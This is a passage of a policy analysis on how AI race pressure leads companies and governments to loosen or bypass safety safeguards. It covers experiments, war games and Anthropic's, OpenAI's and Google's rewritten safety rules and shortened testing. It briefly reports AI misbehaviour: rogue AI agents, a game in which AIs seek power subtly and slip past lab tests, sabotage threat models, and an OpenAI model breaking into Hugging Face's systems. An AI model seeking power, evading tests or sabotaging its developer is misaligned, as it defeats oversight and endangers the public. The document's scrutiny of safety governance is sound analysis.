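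The participants also decided alone, within two minutes, and for tiny stakes. No colleague could object, and choosing Unsafe broke no promise. A lab that bypasses a safeguard has to reinterpret, waive or rewrite something it has already agreed to, often in front of employees who helped to write it. That could make executives more reluctant than the participants were, although executives also have far more to gain.

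### Intelligence Rising

War games resemble the situations in an AI lab or a government more closely than experiments do, but their organizers have less control over what happens. Academics have been developing one about AI races, *Intelligence Rising*, since 2019. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, players usually form four teams, which represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. They play with cards and dice for four or five hours.

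The developers asked three facilitators what they had observed in 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between 2020 and 2024. In most games the companies ended up racing. They emphasized safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. That resembles the least visible kinds of bypass, in which a lab applies a rule late or only in part without changing its public position. Cooperation usually needed intervention from above, for instance by a government. Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative AI.

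These are facilitators' recollections. Nobody coded the players' decisions, so "often" could mean half the games or nearly all of them. People remember dramatic sessions better than dull ones, and some of the people who drew the lessons had created the game. They also kept revising it, so the 43 games did not all test the same thing.

The moderator's judgment also affects the results. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That may well be a sensible judgment, but it means that a game's finding that races are destabilizing partly reflects what its designers already believed.

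The results also depend on the players' assumptions, because someone who plays the head of an AI company does what they think such a person would do. The finding that companies neglect safety in private therefore partly reflects what informed people expect of AI companies. It is weaker evidence of what those companies actually do, especially if the players got their expectations from the same articles about AI races as everyone else.

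### Exercises with officials

RAND's exercises are shorter and more numerous. Rich Girven, writing for its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI in late 2025, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over the previous year, with more than 1,400 player-hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players per run. The players, who included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, take the roles of the senior national security officials who advise the president. The center has now run hundreds of simulations, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

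*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of the scenario closest to an AI race. The players first learn from intelligence reports that China has launched a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that it equates with AGI and asks for direct government support.

Many recommendations were meant to speed up AI development. Participants often advocated capital investment and looser energy regulation, and saw ways to give labs access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who thought the first to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal processes. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

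This is indirect evidence, because energy rules and normal government procedures are not safeguards on AI research. But a procedure that gives several agencies time to object can protect other safeguards, and officials who skip it for one purpose might skip it for others. Sharing classified data would also make a theft more damaging.

Participants also repeatedly raised the problem that they could not tell whether the technical claims were true. A government in that position might relax its rules on the word of a company that would benefit. The players wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly and to judge whether any advantage from being first would last.

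RAND runs the same scenario several times and publishes an after-action report on all the runs, which is more systematic than collecting memories of 43 different games. But the main takeaways describe which beliefs went with which recommendations, without counting how many players held each view. Girven says the goal is preparedness, not prediction.

Several other exercises with officials concern crises in which an AI has already done harm or may be about to:

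- Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten runs with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic.
- Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents.
- Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.
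- CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* comes from a Canadian think tank, which held a full-day exercise in 2025 with the office that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The participants came from government, universities and business.

Because these exercises concern responses to danger, they are better evidence on how governments might impose safeguards than on how they bypass them. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an American exercise in which participants played US agencies facing ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier lab. As the scenario developed, they also had to consider that China might have discovered AGI. The possible loss of control is a reason to stop the lab, and the possible Chinese discovery is a reason to let it hurry, so an exercise like this could show which reason officials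 act on.

The AI Futures Project runs games in which some participants play AIs. In *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes a game with about a dozen players, set in a world where AI advances as fast as in *AI 2027*, the group's forecast. One player was the US president, one represented the whole AI safety community, and Adler played a rogue AI.

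Another player has described two games with different premises. In one, the US government took the danger very seriously and led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was alarmed but had nothing to offer the United States, which was ahead in computing power and unwilling to compromise, and the AIs won easily. The American labs in that game tested their models, and this safeguard failed even though nobody bypassed it. The labs tested mainly for blatant misbehavior, so they missed an AI that sought power more subtly.

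Two games are very little evidence, especially when the premise sets the most important player's attitude in advance. The player who described them was also bound by the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may report what was said but not who said it. The rule probably helps officials and lab staff speak freely, but it makes it hard for outsiders to check, for example, whether current lab employees are quicker than others to relax a safeguard.

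### Where the two methods agree

The experiment recorded every decision and paid players according to their results, but they were online recruits with no expertise. Some of the war games had expert players, but those players had nothing at stake, and nobody published a count of their decisions. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, a result that appears in both is more credible.

In both the experiment and the war games, people responded to what their rivals did. Participants in the experiment were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so, and some of RAND's players were ready to bypass normal government processes when they believed a foreign program could give its owner a decisive advantage. Knowing about a danger was also often not enough to make people careful. Participants in the experiment chose Unsafe more than half the time even when choosing it throughout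 meant a 90% chance of losing everything if they won, and the companies in *Intelligence Rising* talked about safety while neglecting it.

Results from the experiment and the war games appear to conflict on whether it matters who is in charge. In the experiment, people's appetite for risk did not predict how they behaved. In RAND's exercises, the players' views largely determined their advice. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the creators of *Intelligence Rising*, also told Axios that race conditions are "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States."

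The results may differ because the studies measured different things. Fernández Domingos and Han measured how much people like to gamble. RAND's players disagreed about facts, such as how dangerous AGI is and how much the first country to build it would gain. Participants in the experiment had no such disagreements because they were told the exact risk and prize. If this explanation is right, replacing a bold executive with a cautious one may change less than persuading either of them that their country could survive coming second.

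Finally, players in both kinds of study are told that they are in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han described the game as a contest for supremacy, and RAND's scenario opened with a Chinese deadline. Real executives and officials have to judge for themselves whether a rival is close behind, and some will be less sure than the players were. The rates of recklessness in these studies therefore probably apply better to leaders who are already convinced they are in a race than to leaders who still doubt it.

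## How AI companies have rewritten their own safety rules

Unlike players in experiments and war games, frontier labs have made written promises, so outsiders can check what happened to them. Anthropic has left the fullest record. It has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, with a changelog and, for five of the versions, a marked-up copy showing the edits.

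### The first promise and its exceptions

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the one below. ASL-3, for example, was meant for models that could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, but promised to write the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the central promise that Anthropic would pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for the relevant level.

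According to GovAI, the exception let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI would help to stop it. A rival that was merely careless would not have qualified.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, made the exception for competitors much wider. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The 2023 exception applied when Anthropic's AI was needed for defense, while the new one applied when Anthropic's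 restraint would make little difference, which is much more common in a race. Version 2.0 still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and found four places where it had fallen short. Its latest tests were three days late, so version 2.0 extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to show that a model would stay below the threshold even if scaled up sixfold, so version 2.0 dropped the fixed sixfold margin. In the other two cases, Anthropic clarified an ambiguity about changing tests and began to track gaps in its methods.

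None of these lapses looks dangerous, and Anthropic's explanation that frequent deadlines led to rushed testing is plausible. Still, in two of the four cases, Anthropic responded to missing a requirement by loosening it. Outsiders know about the lapses only because Anthropic disclosed them.

### Two small edits in spring 2025

On March 31, 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance. It said that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, so it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In the same update, it added a threshold for helping state weapons programs and split its threshold for automated AI research in two. Anthropic thus said more about which capabilities would worry it next, but it no longer had to say how it would test for them. The old promise would have fallen due seven weeks later, when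 Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards.

The next edit came even closer to the date when the rule would apply. On May 14, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections, Anthropic changed a footnote about which thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard no longer covered a skilled engineer acting alone or an ordinary employee blackmailed by a foreign government.

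Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The biological threat it had in mind involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. They are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's filters for almost any request, than through theft, and few employees could steal a model anyway. For automated AI research, the main worry is that AI systems might sabotage work inside the company, which does not require theft.

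The argument is reasonable if a thief keeps the model. It is weaker if the thief publishes the model, because then anyone can run it without filters, which is the situation Anthropic says it fears. One employee is also enough to steal a model. RAND puts disloyal insiders only at level 3, so protection against them is not an extreme demand.

This change does badly on timing, one of the four tests for telling a revision from a bypass, because it came eight days before the release. It does better on published reasons. It came with an argument about the added risk but no estimate of it. No outside reviewer had to agree, because the policy has the board approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

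Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, has said that people at Anthropic were confused about what the ASL-3 security standard required. He said one interpretation was achievable but not very ambitious, while another was ambitious but not reasonably achievable. The footnote may therefore have changed the text to match what the security team could do in time. However, Anthropic interpreted the capability threshold cautiously, applying ASL-3 to Opus 4 although it was unsure whether the model had crossed it.

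### Version 3.0

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research. That threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned AI to an acceptable level. Anthropic admitted that ruling out this ability was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk even though it had concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

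Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 has no promise to pause whenever safeguards fall short, and no series of safety levels for future models. It also dropped the entry-level researcher threshold. The one that remains is close to the old upper threshold and covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

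| Capability threshold | Anthropic alone | Recommended for all frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Strong argument that individuals and small teams don't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helps expert-backed teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and brief policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND level 4 |
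| Has enough access and skill to sabotage its developer | Report on capabilities, monitoring and risk | Strong argument that the AI will not sabotage work in ways that make a global catastrophe much likelier |
| Doubles the pace of AI progress | Research on stronger security, logs of all critical development work, alignment checks, better tests of its own filters, and outside review of its reports | Strong argument covering state-backed thieves, malicious insiders and dangerous AI goals, probably with security near RAND level 4 |

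Anthropic mostly promises to carry out certain activities itself, but recommends that the industry achieve certain results. Activities are easier to promise, because a lab can complete every project in the last row and still have a model that a foreign state can steal. In the first and third rows, Anthropic says it expects to meet the industry standard too, but does not guarantee it.

A strong argument here means a reasoned case that a reviewer could accept, rather than a fixed list of controls. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is. It says that outside bodies should ideally judge whether the arguments are adequate, but until such bodies exist, each lab judges its own arguments.

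Anthropic has partly replaced its old commitments with two publications. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as binding. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally.

### When Anthropic still promises to wait

The only remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors, and both concern models that reach the last threshold in the table. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong safety argument, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its precautions match theirs.

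These two promises do not cover the most dangerous case, a close race in which at least one rival is careless or secretive. Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor evidence that everyone else is careful, so it has not promised to wait. It has also not promised to wait when it lacks good evidence, and it admits that it will often have too little information to know whether the promises apply. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team could be only as cautious as its lead allowed.

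A third provision applies when a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

GovAI points out that Anthropic's default has reversed. Anthropic used to start from demanding safeguards, which it could lower if rivals had weaker ones. It now starts from less demanding safeguards, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it is clearly ahead. The old policy would have required Anthropic to announce that it was using an exception. It no longer has to make such an announcement, although its Risk Reports must explain any decision that relies on a marginal-risk argument.

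### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is about collective action. If one lab pauses while others continue, the labs with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful lab loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic (2026) adds that three developments had made the old policy unworkable:

- Capability tests turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but it cannot show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models are available.
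- Governments moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade them and other companies to require safeguards. California, New York and the EU began to require published safety frameworks, but safety made little headway at the US federal level.
- The highest levels of protection may be impossible for one company. RAND thought that reaching its level 5 would probably require help from the national security community.

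The last point does not justify all of the change, because RAND's judgment was about level 5 and Anthropic also turned level 4 into a recommendation. The argument for changing level 4 has to be about how long the security would take and what the company would have to give up for it, and Karnofsky makes that argument. He reports that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He believes that the company could not protect its models against state-backed thieves by then without pausing, possibly for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar.

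Karnofsky also says he hoped the original policy would push companies to build safeguards, test rules that governments could later adopt, and create agreement about the risks. Producing a voluntary pause was never its main purpose, he says. In his view, the policy worked when its goals were ambitious but achievable. For example, Anthropic built strong filters against biological misuse, which took cooperation from many departments with other priorities. But he thinks goals that were out of reach distorted the company's judgment, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have had severe consequences. GovAI makes the same point about incentives. If they are right, the strict rule encouraged the least visible kind of bypass, in which a lab decides that its model has not crossed the threshold.

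He also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would persuade anyone. In the current political climate, he expects it would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model implies that rivals should slow down when a lab convincingly commits to caution, but Karnofsky believes some companies close behind the leaders would see that caution as an opportunity. No leading lab has tested this with a long pause, so either prediction could be right.

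### Whether the old policy was a promise

Many critics objected less to the new text than to how Anthropic's staff had described the old one. thezvi quotes an online exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that anyone who thought otherwise had not read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

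Hubinger says in his defense that he was describing where the lines were and never claimed that Anthropic could not move them. The policy always allowed revisions. But an assurance that a company will stop at a line is worth little if the company can move the line when it gets there, and Hubinger's listeners could reasonably have taken him to mean more. Habryka argues that staff benefited from the impression of a firmer commitment, because it made working at Anthropic more acceptable to people worried about AI. He also says that Karnofsky had consistently described the policy as something weaker.

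Some critics saw a pattern. Ruben Bloom recalls that in 2022 Anthropic employees reassured him that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. After it did, he says, the scaling policy became the new reassurance.

Anthropic and its critics disagree less than the tone of the argument suggests. thezvi writes that almost nobody, including people who want Anthropic to pause, thinks it should have paused just because the old policy required it. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held accountable for having made the promise. Hubinger had once thought there was a substantial chance the commitments would force Anthropic to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026, the market's probability was near zero.

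People still disagree about how much to trust the next promise. thezvi treats version 3.0 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, replied to critics that the new commitments still matter because they include more transparency that outsiders can verify.

GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund were negative about the change at first and then became more positive. They see three options that Anthropic had. It could have kept the pause promise and honored it, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and relied on the competitor clause, which would have given it a reason to understate its own contribution to the risk. Or it could have dropped the promise openly, which they prefer.

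Williams and Freund also see drawbacks in dropping the promise. Without it, they argue, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would cause less scandal. Anthropic could state in a Risk Report that the danger is too high and then justify going ahead, which would not cause the same alarm as a pause. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the extra transparency. They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

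### Testing version 3.0

Anthropic changed its rules for the highest levels before it reached them, which is better than waiting until a release was at stake. But it dropped the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out having crossed it. Karnofsky says that he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before Opus 4.6, so that model cannot have been the original motive. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that on the day Anthropic published version 3.0, the US defense secretary gave it an ultimatum to relax its limits on military use. That ultimatum also came too late to be the original motive, and it concerned a separate policy.

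Anthropic did well at publishing its reasons, explaining the change at length and conceding that parts of its original plan had failed. But the changelog entry is two sentences long and refers readers to that explanation. Anthropic published marked-up copies of all four smaller revisions that followed version 3.0, but not of version 3.0 itself, so readers have to find the changes by comparing the texts.

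In announcing the new policy, Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, but it doesn't estimate how much danger the policy would allow once models cross the higher thresholds. Its first Risk Report, published at the same time, covers the danger from its existing models. Nobody without a stake in the change had to approve it.

Version 3.0 therefore counts as bypassing the pause commitment by rewriting it, though Anthropic did so openly and gave serious arguments. Whether the change was justified depends mostly on whether a pause by Anthropic alone would have slowed its rivals or only let them take its place, which cannot be determined from the policy's text.

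### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8, and version 3.4 was still the latest in mid-November. Some of these revisions loosened the policy and others tightened it. In April, Anthropic stated that it remained free to pause in cases the appendix does not cover, and that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Later that month, it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic has also begun to disclose each redaction in the public version.

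The May change to the threshold for novel weapons is harder to classify as a loosening or a tightening. The threshold used to apply to models that significantly help teams backed by experts. It now applies to models that can replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. That standard is probably harder to reach. But the threshold used to cover only weapons that could cause far more damage than COVID-19, and it now includes weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19's.

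The threshold for automated AI research has changed even more often. Anthropic added it in October 2024, split it in March 2025, merged it again in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it in July. Suppose that a company's progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, but the tools restore it to the old pace. Under the July revision, Anthropic does not count this doubling as crossing the threshold, because the trend might simply continue. The rule makes sense for detecting runaway self-improvement, which is Anthropic's aim. But half of the company's progress would depend on AI, and Anthropic no longer has the rule that covered heavy dependence on AI researchers.

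Until July, Anthropic was supposed to give unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular security clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions. It cites its growth and the sensitivity of some material as reasons for the change. The change could well improve security, but it also means fewer people inside the company can notice that a report is misleading.

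Anthropic's record on its non-binding goals is good so far. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it completed an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters in October 2026, almost three months before the target date. It had earlier said it was only moderately confident of success. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in the same month Anthropic planned a policy framework on the pace of AI research. But Anthropic chooses the goals and judges whether it has met them, so early completion may mean either hard work or an easy target.

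### OpenAI's clause, and the trouble with comparisons

OpenAI introduced its own competitor clause when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its exception. It may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has really changed.
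- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
- It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its own safeguards at a more protective level than the other developer's.

The requirement to acknowledge the change publicly is valuable because it lets outsiders criticize a decision they might otherwise not know about. The other requirements are weaker than they look, because OpenAI itself decides whether the landscape has changed and whether the added risk is meaningful. A lab can also stay more protective than a careless rival while giving up most of its safeguards.

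The condition about overall risk depends on a marginal-risk argument, which can mislead even when every lab applies it honestly. Suppose that five labs each create a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe with safeguards and 3% without them, and that these risks add up. With all the safeguards in place, the total is 5%. One careless lab drops its safeguards and raises it to 7%. Each of the others then compares its own contribution with the total at that moment:

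| Labs without safeguards | Total risk | Increase over the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | – |
| 1 | 7% | 40% |
| 2 | 9% | 29% |
| 3 | 11% | 22% |
| 4 | 13% | 18% |
| 5 | 15% | 15% |

Each lab adds the same two percentage points of risk, but each addition looks smaller as the baseline grows. The last lab to drop its safeguards can say that it increases the existing risk by only 15%, although the total has tripled. Each lab's increase would be 40% if measured against the original 5%.

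Marginal-risk arguments are more convincing when a second unguarded model adds little to the risk from the first. Somebody who wants help with a weapon needs only one unguarded model, so if a rival has already released an equally capable one, a second lab's filters may stop very few people. That holds only while the rival's unguarded model stays available, and a lab that drops its own filters removes much of the benefit of fixing or restricting that model. The argument hardly works for accidents and loss of control, because each unsafe model adds its own risk. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, another company's weak safeguards did not reduce the damage.

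The comparison also requires information that labs do not have. Karnofsky has acknowledged that it is very hard for Anthropic to know the state of its competitors' safeguards, or even how capable the models they use only internally are. A lab under pressure can easily assume the worst about its rivals, which allows it to do less on safety itself.

### What scores of company policies measure

Anthropic's record could be unusual, so studies of many companies are also useful. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on their 65 criteria, which cover identifying, analyzing and treating risks and governing that process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%, so the shortfall is common to all twelve. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or a capability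 level at which they would stop development, so most had much less to rewrite than Anthropic did.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping the eight promises that companies made to the US government from 2023 on. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

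A zero does not show that a company left its models unprotected, because the study measures whether outsiders can tell that a company kept its promise. A company with excellent security that kept quiet about it would also have scored zero. Two years after the first promises, outsiders mostly couldn't tell whether companies had kept their promises on weight security.

Scores based on the text of safety policies have a different bias. Detailed commitments raise a company's score when it makes them, but a lab with precise rules has to rewrite them publicly if it wants to loosen them. A lab that said only that it "may consider" a pause can go ahead with a dangerous model without changing its policy. Counting rewritten rules therefore makes Anthropic look worse than companies that promised less. Laws that punish a lab for violating its own framework may strengthen the incentive to be vague. Anthropic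 now meets its legal obligations through a separate document, so regulators would not enforce its best-known policy.

A company can also act more cautiously after loosening its written rules. In November 2026, nine months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes its chief executive as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. The stricter 2023 policy never led to a publicly known pause, so nobody learned whether Anthropic would have honored it. Written policies record what labs promised and when they stopped promising it, but outsiders have to rely on people who were there to learn what happened when a deadline approached and a test was not finished.

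## Reports from inside the labs of checks shortened or skipped

Employees, directors and outside testers have described several occasions when a lab shortened a safety check, skipped it, or decided it did not apply. The earliest well-documented case, from 2022, involves a check that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, its partner and investor.

### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed powerful models before their first release. Microsoft has written that the two companies established the board's procedures in 2021 and used them for several models, including GPT-4. In 2022, however, Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine for users in India before the board had evaluated it.

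Outsiders took years to establish this. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, raised it in June 2024 in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted. According to his second-hand account, Microsoft lacked the board's approval for the India tests, and the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout after learning that Bing was behaving strangely toward users. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, replied that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it.

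In 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the excerpt, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, never told the company's directors that the test had gone ahead without approval. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* adds that one director heard about it from an employee, just after a board meeting that Altman had attended.

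In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to the Indian outlet Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the magazine reported that OpenAI had advised against testing GPT-4 on Bing in India, and Microsoft then confirmed that it had run the test. A month later Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, described the episode in court during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

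It is therefore fairly certain that Microsoft skipped the review. OpenAI's part is less clear. The New Yorker reports that OpenAI advised against the test, while thezvi's *OpenAI #12* lists among the facts in Hagey's excerpt that Altman allowed it. Nobody has publicly established why Microsoft did not wait. Shaw also said in 2024 that a "predecessor" of the safety board had approved the first GPT-4 release in early 2023, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's date of 2021 for the joint procedures.

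The test probably did little harm. Campbell testified that the model was not a huge risk but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful," according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026).

Colleagues have also accused Altman of misreporting what the safety board required. Hagey reported that Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the board's review. The company's top lawyer denied having said so. Murati has since testified that Altman was untruthful about whether a new model needed that review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. thezvi thinks skipping the review was "not crazy" but objects to the alleged misstatement. If Murati is right, Altman was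 telling colleagues whether the review applied to a product he wanted to release.

### Testing in days instead of months

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. That July, The Washington Post reported (in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal) that some safety staff felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Its sources were three people who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. Testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Fortune (2024), also citing unnamed sources, later reported that the testing took nine days.

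A member of OpenAI's preparedness team agreed that the tests took one week and that the timing was "squeezed," but thought a week was enough. The team had rehearsed beforehand and had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in several cities. It had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

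Both sides agree on the week but dispute whether it was long enough. The fallback counts in OpenAI's favor because the company could have kept its launch date even after a bad result, which made a bad result easier to admit. But the fallback would have helped only if the tests caught the problem, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the results, that it would have limited time to analyze them. Employees expected the model to pass, but they were dismayed that OpenAI treated the new procedure as an afterthought.

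Nine months after OpenAI's promise to allow more time, the Financial Times reported that testing had become even shorter. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that would once have taken several months, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). GPT-4 had received six months of testing. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to the updated Preparedness Framework.

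The agreement of eight sources is good evidence that testing became shorter, but weaker evidence that it became worse. Automated tests run quickly, and a small update to an existing model probably needs less testing than GPT-4 did. Other tests can't be sped up, such as a trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, which takes as long as the work itself. Outsiders would need to know which tests OpenAI dropped to judge the change, and the reports mostly cover how long testing lasted.

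### Models released before their safety documents

When labs release a new model, they usually publish a system card or model card that summarizes the safety tests and their results. Outsiders need the card to tell whether the lab did the tests, though it doesn't directly protect anyone.

In spring 2025, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users, calling the release experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In both cases, the lab itself chose the label that determined whether a document was due. Neither case shows that a lab skipped its tests, and OpenAI's reason may have been sound.

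A similar dispute in 2026 was about the tests themselves. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." On February 12, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations.

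Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a Google spokesperson first said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along. This is plausible, but Gallagher is a critic, and Google may have done the extra tests before launch.

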